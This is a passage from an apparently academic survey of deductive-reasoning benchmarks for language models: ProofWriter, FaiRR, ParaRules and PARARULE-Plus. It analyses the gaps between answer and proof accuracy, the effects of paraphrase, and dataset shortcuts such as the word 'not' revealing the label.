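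| Depth | All at once, answers | All at once, proofs | Iterative, answers | Iterative, proofs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No proof | 99.4 | 99.4 | 99.9 | 99.9 |
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 99.9 | 99.8 | 99.3 | 97.8 |
| 2 | 99.8 | 98.8 | 99.7 | 97.3 |
| 3 | 99.8 | 94.5 | 99.2 | 97.1 |
| 4 | 99.3 | 71.4 | 99.1 | 96.5 |
| 5 | 93.7 | 35.1 | 98.8 | 86.4 |

At depth 5, the all-at-once model answered 93.7% of questions correctly but gave a correct proof for only 35.1%. So for at least 58% of the questions, it gave the right answer with a proof that did not match. The iterative model reached 98.8% and 86.4%. (This 86.4% has nothing to do with the identical figure in the comparison with PRover.)

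The all-at-once model's proofs don't support the conclusion that it handles five-step deductions after training on three-step ones, although its answers alone would suggest it does. A model can also get the answer without the full chain, for instance by exploiting the mix of questions, as in RuleTaker's deepest row. If a theory has a rule that makes people green and no rule that makes them not green, the model can use this to choose between "true" and "false", and it needs the chain only to rule out "unknown".

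Results from a smaller T5, with 770 million parameters, suggest even more strongly that answering and proving are different skills here. In the same open-world test, the smaller all-at-once model answered 98.9% of depth-5 questions correctly, compared with 93.7% for the large model, but its proof accuracy was worse, at 24.4%. In the closed-world test, the smaller model was again better on answers (92.3% against 72.9%) and worse on proofs (12.4% against 27.4%). If the answers came from the written proofs, the model with better proofs should also have had better answers.

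Tafjord and colleagues also used the all-at-once model to check its own proofs. For each step, they asked it as a separate question whether the conclusion followed from the cited facts and rule. Nearly all correct proofs passed when they were no deeper than those in training. At depth 5, the model trained to depth 3 produced a proof that matched a stored one for 35.1% of questions, but only 16.4% had a proof that also passed this check. Because the model is almost perfect on such one-step questions, the researchers attribute failed checks to wrong intermediate conclusions, which can occur even when a proof cites the right sentences in the right arrangement.

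### FaiRR: making the answer depend on the proof

Sanyal, Singh and Ren (2022), in *FaiRR*, read such gaps as a sign that the answer and the proof come from different reasoning paths. They built a system, also called FaiRR, that cannot reach a conclusion without first choosing the sentences to derive it from. It splits each step among three separately trained networks:

- The rule selector reads the statement in question and the whole theory, and picks one rule or decides to stop.
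- The fact selector reads the statement, the chosen rule and the facts, but none of the other rules. It picks the facts that the rule needs.
- The composer reads only the chosen rule and facts, and writes the conclusion.

On the Nora theory, the rule selector might pick "If someone is quiet then they are kind" and the fact selector might pick "Nora is quiet". The composer receives only those two sentences and generates "Nora is kind", which becomes a fact for the next round. After the last round, a simple program checks whether the conclusions include the statement or its negation. The proof is a record of what the selectors picked, so the system doesn't have to write one separately.

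The selectors also take the question as input, so FaiRR doesn't derive everything that follows from the theory. It ran about 3.5 times faster than the iterative ProofWriter on average. It was also more robust when the researchers replaced the names in the theories with unfamiliar ones. But it often stopped too early, which accounted for 80% of the errors in a sample of 50.

The next table compares FaiRR with the smaller versions of ProofWriter at depth 5 in the open world. All three systems were trained only up to depth 3.

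| System | Answers (% correct) | Proofs (% correct) | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProofWriter, all at once | 98.9 | 24.4 | 74.5 |
| ProofWriter, iterative | 96.5 | 82.3 | 14.2 |
| FaiRR | 79.2 | 68.1 | 11.1 |

FaiRR has the smallest gap but also the lowest answer accuracy, and its proofs are worse than those of the iterative ProofWriter. Sanyal and colleagues base their argument on how the scores change from depth 4 to depth 5. FaiRR's answers and proofs both fell by more than nine points. The all-at-once model's proofs fell by about 22 points and the iterative model's by about 11, while both models' answers fell by only about one point.

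I find this argument convincing for the all-at-once model but much weaker for the iterative one. The iterative model answers by looking up the question among the conclusions it has derived, so its answers clearly depend on its steps. FaiRR itself has a gap of 11 points, although its design forces every derived conclusion through the selected sentences, so a gap of that size can arise without separate processes. For example, the fact selector might pick one fact too many and the composer might still write the right conclusion. The iterative model's gap is only three points larger than FaiRR's, but the all-at-once model's gap is nearly seven times as large and needs another explanation.

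### Is the marking too strict?

One possible explanation is that exact matching marks a proof wrong for even a small error, and long proofs have more places for errors. Saha, Ghosh and colleagues report that PRover correctly predicted an average of six of the seven connections in a depth-5 proof, although only 65.1% of its depth-5 proofs were perfect. A reader could easily take this to mean that most of the failed proofs were nearly correct.

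If the average covers all depth-5 proofs, the arithmetic suggests the opposite. The perfect proofs lack no connections, so the other 35% must be missing an average of almost three each. PRover's errors in choosing sentences vary in severity. Among the depth-5 proofs with the wrong set of facts and rules, 25% contained everything necessary plus something extra, which is arguably a minor fault. Another 42% had nothing extra but lacked necessary facts or rules, so they don't prove their conclusions.

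Accumulated errors can't explain the all-at-once model's 35.1% at depth 5 either. The model got 94.5% of open-world proofs right at depth 3, the deepest level in its training. If errors were independent and equally likely at each step, that would mean about 98% accuracy per step, and about 91% of five-step proofs would be right. A model trained up to depth 5 did score 91.4%. Strict marking therefore plausibly lowers the score by about nine points at depth 5, but the model trained to depth 3 scored another 56 points lower.

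This still doesn't show that the model reached its answers by a shortcut. It had never had to write a proof with more than three steps, so it may have computed the answers soundly but been unable to write the longer proofs in this notation. The experiment can't distinguish that from a shortcut, but it does rule out using the written proof as an account of how the model reached its answer.

Gontier, Sinha and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Systematic Generalization in Neural Proof Generation with Transformers*, found a similar mismatch, though they accepted any proof in which every step was valid rather than requiring an exact match. They trained small transformers on stories about family relations. The proofs were mostly invalid at lengths the models had not trained on. On templated stories, models trained to answer without a proof tended to do better than those that had to write one first.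 The researchers warned that models might produce proofs "in a decoupled way" from the answer, which could mislead users into thinking the model had explained itself. Accuracy improved when the researchers supplied the correct proof before the answer, so the models could use a good proof.

Learning to prove can also help a model answer questions, at least when it uses the same underlying network for both, as PRover does. PRover models trained only on depth-0 questions scored 68.7% on the full test up to depth 5, compared with 53.5% for the RuleTaker model trained on the same questions. Saha, Ghosh and colleagues attribute the gain to the extra information in the proofs.

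Large language models that have seen only a few worked examples can also reach correct answers through incorrect reasoning. In *LAMBADA*, Kazemi, Kim and colleagues (2022) checked 50 depth-5 ProofWriter problems that the 540-billion-parameter PaLM had answered correctly while writing out its reasoning. Only 28% of the reasoning chains were correct, and the most common error was inventing facts or rules. With a different prompting method, *Concise and Organized Perception Facilitates Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2023) reports invalid steps in only 7 of 100 correctly answered depth-5 problems. People judged the reasoning in both cases, so exact matching doesn't explain PaLM's low figure.

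More recent work on formal proofs supports part of the complaint about strictness. In *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism*, Arkoudas and Batzoglou (2026) built a checker that forgives minor slips of form and locates the first substantive error. They found that leading models often planned proofs well even when they were unreliable at carrying them out in formal notation. But the models also often wrote faulty steps that they rejected when shown them in isolation. Tafjord and colleagues looked for the same kind of disagreement by asking about each step separately.

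### What a one-step proof guarantees

Tafjord and colleagues argue that the iterative model's proofs are faithful by construction, because they consist of steps the model took. This is true of the chain as a whole, because if the model had not derived "Nora is kind", it would not have been in the theory for the next step.

Within a single step, it is less clear that the proof shows how the model reached its conclusion. The iterative model reads the entire theory and writes the conclusion before the sentences that supposedly support it, so it has the all-at-once model's problem on a smaller scale. Sanyal and colleagues give an example with two sentences, "If someone is blue then they are quiet" and "Chris is blue". The model correctly concluded that Chris is quiet. When they added "Steve is blue", the model concluded that Dave is quiet, although the theory mentions nobody called Dave, and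 cited the rule and the fact about Chris.

The researchers picked this example from the model's errors on theories with unfamiliar names, so it doesn't show how often such errors happen. Given the model's scores, they must be rare on ordinary ProofWriter theories. But the example does show that the cited sentences need not determine the conclusion, even in a one-step proof. FaiRR's composer can also make mistakes, such as writing "the oliver is young" instead of "Oliver is young", but the fact about Steve can't affect its output because the composer never receives it.

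### Listing conclusions and finding missing facts

ProofWriter also includes two tasks that need no true-or-false question. In one, enumeration, the model must list everything that follows from a theory, up to 21 conclusions. The iterative model already does this. On open-world theories with conclusions at least five steps deep, it produced exactly the right list 94.8% of the time. A model that wrote the whole list at once, after training on shallower theories, did so 48.9% of the time.

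The other task is abduction, which here means finding a single fact that would make an unprovable statement provable. In one example, the statement is "Dave is rough", and the rules include that young people are smart and that smart people are rough. The paper gives "Dave is young" and "Dave is smart" as the two possible answers. But the theory as printed also includes a rule that all white people are smart, so "Dave is white" should work too. Either the example contains a misprint or its answer key is incomplete.

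The model found exactly the right set of missing facts for 93.5% of the questions drawn from the deepest theories. About 70% of those questions had at least one such fact, which is some evidence that near misses are not rare in random theories. Their rarity had been one possible reason for RuleTaker's trouble with deleted sentences. However, the questions may not be a representative sample of unprovable statements, and most of the missing facts completed a proof of only one step.

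## ParaRules: the same rules reworded by people

Apart from the bird and circuit puzzles, all the problems so far use a few fixed sentence patterns that appear many thousands of times in a model's training data. For ParaRules, Clark and colleagues had crowdworkers rewrite templated facts and rules in their own words, and labelled the questions according to the logic of the original sentences. They describe ParaRules as a test of paraphrasing only, and as a small first step towards ordinary language.

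### From templates to reworded theories

The researchers generated 10,000 new theories and cut them into pieces. Each piece was either a rule or a "fact group", which is all of a theory's facts about one person. Crowdworkers then reworded the pieces creatively. In an example from the paper, the fact group "Alan is blue, rough and young" could be reworded as "Alan is on the young side, but rough. He often feels rather blue."

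A program checked every rewording and rejected any that left out a key property of the original or added a new one. In the fact groups, the researchers replaced the person's name with a blank, so that a description of Alan could later be reused for Bob or Charlie.

A program recombined these pieces into the final theories by drawing fact groups at random, filling in names and adding randomly drawn rules. It kept the formula behind each piece, so it could still derive every conclusion. It discarded theories that contained a contradiction or had no conclusion at least three steps deep, then chose questions the same way as for RuleTaker.

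ParaRules has 40,022 questions on 2,403 theories. The training set has 28,010 questions, and the test set has 8,008 questions on 482 theories. No rewording appears in both sets, so a model cannot pass the test by memorising what a particular sentence means.

One published theory describes Alan as round, red, kind and green, and adds that he "tends to be rather blue". Its four rules form a chain, and the table lists them in the order a proof would use them. The paper prints only the reworded sentences, so the middle column is a reconstruction.

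| Reworded rule | Underlying rule | What follows about Alan |
|---|---|---|
| "A kind person will certainly be young." | kind → young | young (depth 1) |
| "Young, kind people have a habit of being nice." | young ∧ kind → nice | nice (depth 2) |
| "A quite nice person who is red and green is also big." | nice ∧ red ∧ green → big | big (depth 3) |
| "Any big, kind person that turns red is cold to the touch." | big ∧ kind ∧ red → cold | cold (depth 4) |

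### What the rewording leaves out

The logic in ParaRules is simpler than in much of RuleTaker. Its theories contain only properties of people, with no relations such as chasing or liking, and its facts and rules contain no negation. The questions in the published example, such as "Alan is nice", are still templated.

The automatic check also limits rewording, because every property has to appear by name. A sentence that used "chilly" for "cold" would presumably have been rejected, so ParaRules is a weak test of how models handle synonyms. A program could translate all four rules in the table by picking out the property words, ignoring everything else and treating the last property as the conclusion. Four rules are a small sample, and some workers may have put the conclusion first, but these four show how much of the original a rewording can preserve.

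Splitting the theories into pieces has a similar effect. Because workers reworded each piece separately, no sentence combines a rule with a fact about Bob or refers back to another fact group, both of which happen in ordinary prose.

Because the check covered the words but not the logic, a sentence would have passed even if a worker had accidentally reversed a rule, so that young people were kind. Such mistakes are probably rare, because models trained on other rewordings later answered about 99% of the test questions correctly, and these models could not have predicted random mistakes in sentences they had never seen.

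ParaRules may also differ from RuleTaker in rule length, not only in wording. Two of the four rules in the table have three conditions, one more than RuleTaker's generator allows. If so, a model trained only on RuleTaker would face longer rules as well as unfamiliar sentences. Testing the same models on templated versions of the ParaRules theories would have separated the two effects, but the paper reports no such test.

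### Is someone who "often feels blue" blue?

The labels depend on each rewording meaning the same as the original, but many differ slightly. If Alan tends to be blue, there may be times when he isn't. "He often feels rather blue" has the same problem, and most readers would also take "blue" to mean sad. In the theory with the four rules, Charlie has blue eyes. ParaRules treats Alan's mood and Charlie's eye colour as the same property, so a rule about blue people applies to both.

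Charlie also has green teeth. Clark and colleagues accept that, strictly speaking, this does not justify the conclusion that Charlie is green, but they consider it desirable for a model to tolerate such differences in phrasing. Elsewhere in the paper, they give "It often rains in Seattle in winter" as an example of a sentence whose formal meaning is unclear, yet in ParaRules "often feels rather blue" simply means "is blue".

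These doubts add up over the steps of a proof. "Alan is cold" counts as true, but a careful reader could object to three of the four steps. Having a habit of being nice isn't quite the same as being nice, the next rule applies to someone "quite nice", and the last applies to a person who turns red, but Alan is already red. The reader might reasonably answer "probably" or "not necessarily", and either answer would count as wrong.

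In ParaRules, words like "often" and "tends to" are meant to be ignored, but a model can't learn this convention without seeing the dataset. Some of an untrained model's errors may therefore come from a different reading of the rules, as with the car that has no gas. The convention is easy to learn from a few hundred labelled examples, because the hedges never affect the answer.

### Scores without training on reworded text

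Clark and colleagues ran their five RuleTaker models on the ParaRules test without further training. They also trained a sixth model on both ParaRules and the RuleTaker questions up to depth 3. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

| Model | All questions | Depth 0 | Depth 1 | Depth 2 | Depth 3 | Depth 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depth-0 model | 52.9 | 75.5 | 59.9 | 33.2 | 6.9 | 4.2 |
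| Depth-1 model | 60.1 | 86.2 | 69.3 | 34.4 | 8.0 | 6.3 |
| Depth-2 model | 61.4 | 83.2 | 73.1 | 40.7 | 8.4 | 7.0 |
| Depth-3 model | 66.1 | 84.5 | 75.7 | 49.3 | 21.7 | 18.3 |
| Depth-5 model | 66.6 | 85.8 | 73.6 | 48.6 | 26.6 | 25.4 |
| Depth-3 data plus ParaRules | 98.8 | 99.8 | 99.3 | 98.2 | 96.7 | 90.1 |

The depth-5 model did best among the models not trained on reworded text, scoring 66.6%, compared with 99.2% on its own templated test. The paper's abstract says that the models "transfer well" to paraphrased rulebases, which fits the last row much better than the other five.

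Even the 66.6% figure depends heavily on the mix of questions. Saha and colleagues report 2,968 questions at depth 0, 2,406 at depth 1, 1,443 at depth 2, 1,036 at depth 3 and 142 at depth 4, so two thirds of the test is at depths 0 and 1, where the model did best. If every depth counted equally, the average would be (85.8 + 73.6 + 48.6 + 26.6 + 25.4) / 5, or 52.0%, about 15 points lower. That isn't a better summary, because it gives 142 questions as much influence as 2,968.

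The scores at depths 3 and 4 are far below the 50% expected from guessing. The cause is the "false unless stated" habit from RuleTaker, which we can check almost exactly here. As in RuleTaker, each theory has one provable statement and one negated provable statement at every depth. Sanyal and colleagues list 482 test theories, so there are 964 such questions at each depth from 0 to 3. The remaining questions are about statements that have no proof.

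A model that assumed nothing could be proved would call every positive statement false and every negated one true, without reading the theory. It would get all the questions without a proof right and all the others wrong. The next table compares this strategy with the measured scores.

| Depth | Questions | Without a proof | Score if nothing is provable (%) | Depth-0 model (%) | Depth-5 model (%) |
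|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2,968 | 2,004 | 67.5 | 75.5 | 85.8 |
| 1 | 2,406 | 1,442 | 59.9 | 59.9 | 73.6 |
| 2 | 1,443 | 479 | 33.2 | 33.2 | 48.6 |
| 3 | 1,036 | 72 | 6.9 | 6.9 | 26.6 |

At depths 1 to 3, the depth-0 model's scores match the strategy's to the decimal, so the model evidently did not use the rules. Its depth-4 score also matches if six of the 142 questions at that depth have no proof.

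A dataset from 2026 supports this reconstruction. Huang and colleagues noticed that always answering "unknown" scores high on shallow questions and near zero on deep ones. So for their own ParaRules test they drew equal numbers of true, false and unknown answers at each depth, which means guessing always scores 33.3% (small models without ParaRules training scored between 36% and 57%). The rarest answer at each depth limits the size of such a test. The counts above, with six at depth 4, allow 4,563 questions, and their test has 4,566. The other three probably come from the handful of questions deeper than depth 4.

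Balancing makes the scores much easier to interpret, but it leaves few deep questions. By the same count, the balanced test has only 216 questions at depth 3 and 18 at depth 4, so it mostly tests short proofs.

### How many provable statements the models recognised

The questions at depth 0 are the most revealing because they require no deduction. To judge whether Alan is blue, a model only has to find the sentence that describes him as blue. The depth-0 model was trained to look up such facts and answered all of these questions correctly in templated English. On ParaRules, it scored 75.5%, only eight points more than it would have scored without reading the text. If it got every question without a proof right, as it apparently did at the other depths, it missed about three quarters of the questions about stated facts, answering only about 237 of 964 correctly.

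The same calculation gives a lower limit on the depth-5 model's accuracy on questions that have a proof. If the model got every question without a proof right, it answered 56% of the questions with a proof correctly at depth 0, 34% at depth 1, 23% at depth 2, 21% at depth 3 and 22% at depth 4. If it got some of the questions without a proof wrong, these percentages were higher. But at depth 3 the figure can't have been more than 29%, because so few questions there have no proof.

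Clark and colleagues correctly report that the model did better on questions that require less inference, but part of the drop from 85.8% to 25.4% comes from the changing mix of questions. On the lower-limit figures, the model's success with provable statements fell by more than half between depths 0 and 2 and then levelled off.

Other models did no better without training on reworded text. In *Multi-Step Deductive Reasoning Over Natural Language*, Bao, Peng and colleagues (2022) trained RoBERTa again on templated questions up to depth 2, 3 or 5, and these models scored 57% to 59% on the reworded questions. They use the name PARARULES for the whole RuleTaker collection and call the reworded part "NatLang". Their models were also weaker on templates, mostly scoring 90% to 95% at depths they had trained on, so the lower scores on reworded text are not surprising.

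The iterative version of ProofWriter, which derives one conclusion at a time, scored 62.13% when Sanyal and colleagues tested it on ParaRules after training on templates. They used open-world data, in which about half of the ParaRules answers should be "unknown", so always answering "unknown" would score about 50%. If the model got all the unknowns right, it answered only about a quarter of the other questions correctly.

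This result is surprising because the iterative model had handled longer proofs well. But working step by step does not help much if the model can't recognise the facts and rules needed for the first step. The program around the model may also cause part of the loss, because it looks for the statement being tested among the derived conclusions. "Alan is blue" does not match "He often feels rather blue", so the model would first have to restate the fact in templated form, which it had never learned to do.

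### Scores after training on reworded text

Models score much higher when they also train on ParaRules. Bao and colleagues' version rose to 96.2%, and the 2020 model reached 98.8%. Later systems that also produce proofs reached similar scores. All four systems in the next table trained on templated questions up to depth 3 and the ParaRules training set. "Proofs" is the percentage of questions with both a correct answer and a matching proof.

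| Depth | RuleTaker, answers | PRover, answers | ProofWriter, answers | FaiRR, answers | PRover, proofs | ProofWriter, proofs | FaiRR, proofs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99.8 | 99.7 | 99.9 | 100 | 99.4 | 99.9 | 100 |
| 1 | 99.3 | 98.6 | 99.3 | 99.6 | 97.3 | 99.3 | 99.6 |
| 2 | 98.2 | 98.2 | 98.3 | 97.6 | 88.7 | 97.7 | 97.4 |
| 3 | 96.7 | 96.5 | 98.2 | 95.4 | 89.9 | 96.5 | 95.1 |
| 4 | 90.1 | 88.0 | 91.5 | 91.6 | 76.1 | 83.1 | 91.6 |
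| All | 98.8 | 98.4 | 99.1 | 98.7 | 95.1 | 98.5 | 98.6 |

ProofWriter scored 99.1% for answers and 98.5% for proofs on ParaRules, but it had also trained on ParaRules, as Tafjord and colleagues state in the same appendix. It had therefore already seen the same kinds of hedges and the convention for ignoring them. The heading above the scores calls ParaRules "OOD" (out-of-domain), which wrongly suggests that ProofWriter transfers almost perfectly to paraphrased text. The 62.13% score does measure transfer, although it comes from a different version of ProofWriter.

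The proofs are also a little less demanding than those for templated problems. In ParaRules, a proof cites a whole fact group instead of a single fact, as Saha and colleagues explain in the appendix to *multiPRover*. To use the fact that Alan is kind, a model only has to cite the description of Alan, so the proof doesn't show whether the model picked the right property from it.

Sanyal and colleagues conclude that FaiRR handles paraphrases better than ProofWriter because it does better at higher depths, but the evidence is thin. At depths 2 and 3, FaiRR is slightly behind on both answers and proofs. It is clearly ahead only on depth-4 proofs, where the 8.5-point difference amounts to 12 of 142 questions. It is still impressive that FaiRR kept up, because this version of ProofWriter was built on an 11-billion-parameter T5 model and FaiRR uses much smaller models.

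Rewording seems to have made deep questions harder, even after training. In the depth-4 row, all four systems answered between 88% and 92% of questions correctly, whereas the RuleTaker model trained up to depth 3 had scored 98.8% on templated depth-4 questions. At that rate, it would have made about two mistakes on 142 questions, but the model trained on ParaRules made 14. Longer rules might explain some of this difference. The small number of depth-4 questions in the ParaRules training set might too, although the templated model was trained on none at that depth.

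Pretraining on ordinary text also seems to help. Bao and colleagues compared RoBERTa with their own small recurrent network, in which only the word vectors were pretrained. They trained both models on all the data, including the reworded part. When they added reworded questions to the depth-3 test, RoBERTa's accuracy hardly changed (97.9% to 97.2%), while the recurrent network's accuracy dropped from 92.7% to 88.3%.

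Models don't need to train on much reworded text to recover accuracy. Sanyal and colleagues trained FaiRR on templated problems and gradually added parts of the ParaRules training set. FaiRR did about as badly as ProofWriter with no reworded text, but its proof accuracy was already reasonable with 10% of the set, or roughly 2,800 questions.

### Poor reading or deduction tied to the wording

The low zero-shot scores have two possible explanations. The models may have learned a general method of deduction from the templates but been unable to read the new sentences well enough to apply it. Or their deduction may itself have been tied to the templates, so that they had learned to combine sentences such as "If someone is kind then they are young" and "Young people are nice" but had no method that worked on other sentences with the same meaning.

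Depth-0 questions require no deduction, yet the models still missed many of the facts, so poor reading was at least part of the problem. It could also account for the low scores on deeper questions. Suppose the depth-5 model read each sentence correctly 56% of the time, the lower limit of its success rate on stated facts, and then reasoned perfectly. A one-step proof needs at least two sentences, so it would succeed at most 31% of the time. Two-step proofs would succeed at most 18% of the time, and three-step proofs at most 10%. The actual model's success rates were at least 34%, 23% and 21%, respectively.

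This estimate is crude because it assumes that rules are as hard to read as facts and that errors are independent, and it is too pessimistic about the longer proofs. But it shows that even a model that reasoned flawlessly would have scored very badly if it read this poorly, so the steep drop with depth is no evidence that the models couldn't reason.

FaiRR's quick recovery with 10% of the data seems to support the same conclusion. It seems more likely that FaiRR learned to ignore "often" and "tends to" from a few thousand examples than that it learned deduction from scratch. However, it didn't have to start from scratch, because it was still training on the templated problems.

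This argument is weakened because ParaRules teaches more than wording. Its training questions are labeled and some need four or more steps, so a model can also learn deduction from them. Bao and colleagues' results suggest that this happens. When they added the reworded examples to templated training data up to depth 3, accuracy on templated questions also rose, by about two to three points at depths 0 to 3, four at depth 4 and six at depth 5. These are single training runs, and some of the gain may come from having more data. But if reworded examples improve deduction on templated text, they can also improve it on reworded text, so the recovery would not show that the model had only lacked the ability to read the new wording.

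A model could also have scored 98.8% if its deduction depended on the wording. It would have learned a second set of sentence patterns for the paraphrases, with no method common to both sets. The remaining weakness at depth 4 fits this explanation slightly better, since a model that could chain any sentences it understood should have done almost as well there as on templates. But this is weak evidence, because it rests on 14 errors that could have several other causes.

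On balance, poor reading is the better-supported explanation, mainly because the failures begin before any deduction is needed. That doesn't mean the deduction was sound or general. If a model can't understand the sentences, its score is almost no evidence of how well it would have reasoned from them.

One experiment could separate the two explanations. A researcher could train a model on templated questions up to depth 3 and reworded questions only at depths 0 and 1, then test it on reworded questions at depths 2 to 4. The model would have learned to interpret reworded sentences and to chain templated ones, but not to chain reworded ones. If its deduction were independent of wording, it should do well without further training. Otherwise, it should fail in much the same way as the RuleTaker model trained only to depth 1, which scored 36.8% at depth 2.

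## PARARULE-Plus: rewording by template on a larger scale

Extending ParaRules is expensive because people have to write the sentences, and the dataset has few deep questions. Bao and colleagues released PARARULE-Plus in 2021 to generate many more deep questions automatically. *AbductionRules* (Young, Bao and colleagues, 2022) describes it as a compromise between RuleTaker and ParaRules, in which a program rewords the rules using various templates.

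RuleTaker also has few deep questions. Bao and colleagues count 290,435 training questions at depth 0 in RuleTaker and ParaRules combined, but only 7,325 at depth 5. PARARULE-Plus has about 90,000 training questions at each depth from 2 to 5, and none at depths 0 and 1. Like RuleTaker, it uses the closed-world assumption.

### Filling in a fixed problem

To make a problem, the generator chooses up to four people or animals and gives each one properties from a single group of related words, such as "big", "strong", "high" and "huge".

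In one published problem, Fiona is strong, huge and high, Anne is short and thin, Harry is smart, kind and wealthy, and Bob is sad, poor and dull. The theory has eight rules:

| Rule | Underlying formula |
|---|---|
| Strong people are smart. | strong → smart |
| If someone is short and thin then they are little. | short ∧ thin → little |
| If someone is sad and poor then they are rough. | sad ∧ poor → rough |
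| If someone is smart and kind then they are nice. | smart ∧ kind → nice |
| All little people are small. | little → small |
| All smart people are kind. | smart → kind |
| All nice people are quiet. | nice → quiet |
| All rough people are bad. | rough → bad |

The question is whether Anne is small. She is short and thin, so she is little, and because she is little, she is small. The answer is "true", and it takes two inference steps to reach (depth 2).

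The rules use three sentence patterns, all of which RuleTaker already had. In published problems of this kind, the patterns always come in the same order. The first rule has the short form, the next three start with "If" and the last four start with "All". The generator loads a template and fills in the names and properties. The templates cover people and animals, each with and without negation, at four depths, so the nearly 400,000 questions seem to come from 16 templates.

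PARARULE-Plus varies the vocabulary much more than the structure of the sentences. Its facts are as bare as RuleTaker's, and it has no phrases like "tends to be rather blue", so its variety is very different from that of human rewording.

The word groups make the theories sound more natural, but they also bring back some of the everyday knowledge that invented facts were meant to exclude. A reader told only that Anne is short and thin would guess that she is small without reading any rule.

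Some depth labels are one step too high. In one problem labelled depth 2, a wolf is lazy, slow and sleepy, and the question is whether it is dull. The intended proof derives "sleepy" from "lazy" and "slow", then applies the rule that sleepy animals are dull. But the theory already states that the wolf is sleepy, so the proof needs only one rule and has depth 1. The same error occurs in other animal problems.

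### What the extra training changed

Bao and colleagues trained RoBERTa on four selections of RuleTaker questions, with and without PARARULE-Plus, and tested each model on RuleTaker and ParaRules questions. Each cell shows the percentage of correct answers without PARARULE-Plus, then with it.

| Test questions | Trained to depth 2 | Trained to depth 3 | To depth 3, plus ParaRules | Trained to depth 5 |
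|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depth 0 | 97.1 → 94.6 | 94.6 → 90.1 | 96.8 → 96.5 | 95.3 → 96.3 |
| Depth 1 | 94.3 → 87.7 | 90.7 → 84.7 | 93.3 → 93.7 | 90.9 → 88.1 |
| Depth 2 | 93.3 → 86.8 | 90.2 → 87.3 | 93.2 → 92.7 | 90.2 → 83.9 |
| Depth 3 | 56.2 → 77.1 | 90.2 → 86.2 | 92.6 → 90.4 | 90.7 → 82.6 |
| Depth 4 | 48.1 → 67.5 | 86.3 → 85.2 | 90.4 → 89.7 | 88.8 → 83.2 |
| Depth 5 | 45.2 → 66.1 | 85.6 → 88.8 | 91.6 → 92.3 | 93.3 → 93.4 |
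| Reworded by people | 57.3 → 55.7 | 57.9 → 59.3 | 96.2 → 97.0 | 59.4 → 64.9 |

Bao and colleagues conclude that PARARULE-Plus corrects the shortage of deep questions and improves generalisation to greater depths. The first column supports this, with gains of 19 to 21 points at depths 3 to 5, but the other columns mostly don't. Accuracy rose in 11 of the 28 comparisons and fell in 17. The model already trained to depth 5 lost about eight points at depth 3 and six at depth 4, even though PARARULE-Plus had added about 90,000 questions at each of those depths.

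Even the large gains are less impressive than they look. The model in the first column still reached only 66.1% at depth 5, although PARARULE-Plus had added questions of that depth to its training. The model trained only on RuleTaker questions up to depth 3 scored 85.6% at depth 5. A moderate number of RuleTaker's own questions therefore helped more than a very large number of deeper ones from PARARULE-Plus.

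The bottom row is the most relevant to paraphrasing. PARARULE-Plus raised the depth-5 model's score on human rewordings from 59.4% to 64.9%, a real improvement if another training run would reproduce it. The depth-2 model's score fell slightly. All three models without ParaRules training remained more than 30 points behind the model trained on it. This is unsurprising, since PARARULE-Plus adds no sentence patterns that RuleTaker lacks.

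### Changing the order or form of the rules

The same paper reports that RoBERTa depends on the order of the rules. ConceptRules, another generated dataset, has a simplified version with rules in a fixed order and a full version with rules in random order. After training on the simplified version, RoBERTa scored 99.7% on new problems of the same kind but 50.3% on the full version, which is no better than guessing. Two small recurrent networks also lost accuracy but still scored 72.9% and 74.7%.

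Bao and colleagues infer that RoBERTa had learned a false regularity from the unshuffled rules. This may well be true, but the test changed more than the order of the rules. The full version has 4,048 entities instead of 385 and 24 relations instead of seven. The recurrent networks were tested on the same unfamiliar words and did better, so vocabulary alone probably doesn't explain RoBERTa's collapse. However, the researchers report reshuffling the rules in every batch when training their recurrent networks on RuleTaker data. If they did this for ConceptRules too, but not for RoBERTa, the recurrent networks had an unfair advantage.

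RoBERTa can learn to handle random order. When it trained on the full version, it scored 99.5% there and 92.7% on the simplified one.

Young and colleagues ran a cleaner test, which shuffled the sentences and left everything else alone. They tested T5 on abduction, the task of finding a missing fact. They adapted the PARARULE-Plus generator so that each rule had three conditions and some individual met exactly two of them. For example, suppose a squirrel is kind and quiet, and anything smart, kind and quiet is round. Given that the squirrel is round, the model should answer that it is smart.

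They trained T5 on animal problems in the original fixed order, then made the test problems harder in stages:

| Test problems | Correct answers (%) |
|---|---|
| Same order and templates as in training | 100 |
| Sentences shuffled | 99.3 |
| Rules also reworded by template | 48.0 |
| Misleading rules also added | 28.8 |

Shuffling the sentences hardly mattered here, so transformers trained on fixed-order problems do not always depend on sentence order. But the task needs only one rule, and a model that has to chain several might rely more on their order.

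Accuracy fell by half after the rewording, even though the program used only 16 patterns. A typical result is "Things that are smart, are kind, and are quiet, are also round." The program also shuffled the three conditions. In the original problems, the missing condition was always in the same place, and the researchers calculate that a model relying only on that position would have kept only a third of its accuracy. T5 did better than that, so it had learned something more general, but the experiment doesn't separate the effect of the new wording from that of the new positions.

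Training on reworded rules carried over in part to other subject matter. Another T5 model, trained on the original animal problems and on reworded problems about people, scored 76.7% on reworded animal problems, compared with 48.0% for the model trained without reworded problems.

PARARULE-Plus has neither protection. Its rules are unshuffled, and each position in a skeleton always uses the same sentence pattern.

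### The word "not" gives away the answer

*Reasoning Bias of Next Token Prediction Training* (Lin, Zhang and Xu, 2025) revealed a more serious fault. The paper compared training a small GPT-2 model from scratch to predict every word of a problem with training it to predict only the answer. Both methods easily reached 100% on PARARULE-Plus.

They found that every true statement in the dataset has the form "A is B" and every false one has the form "A is not B". A model can therefore get full marks without reading the theory, by answering "false" whenever the statement contains "not" and "true" otherwise.

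The published data fit this description. In a sample of 100 questions covering all four depths, none of the 46 true statements contains "not", and all 54 false ones do.

The fault comes from how the questions are generated. According to Bao and colleagues, the answer to every question can be derived from the facts and rules, so true statements are provable and false ones are provable statements with "not" added. RuleTaker balances these with statements that have no proof, such as "Anne is smart" (false) or "Anne is not smart" (true) in the theory above. PARARULE-Plus leaves such statements out, so whether a statement contains "not" is enough to determine the answer.

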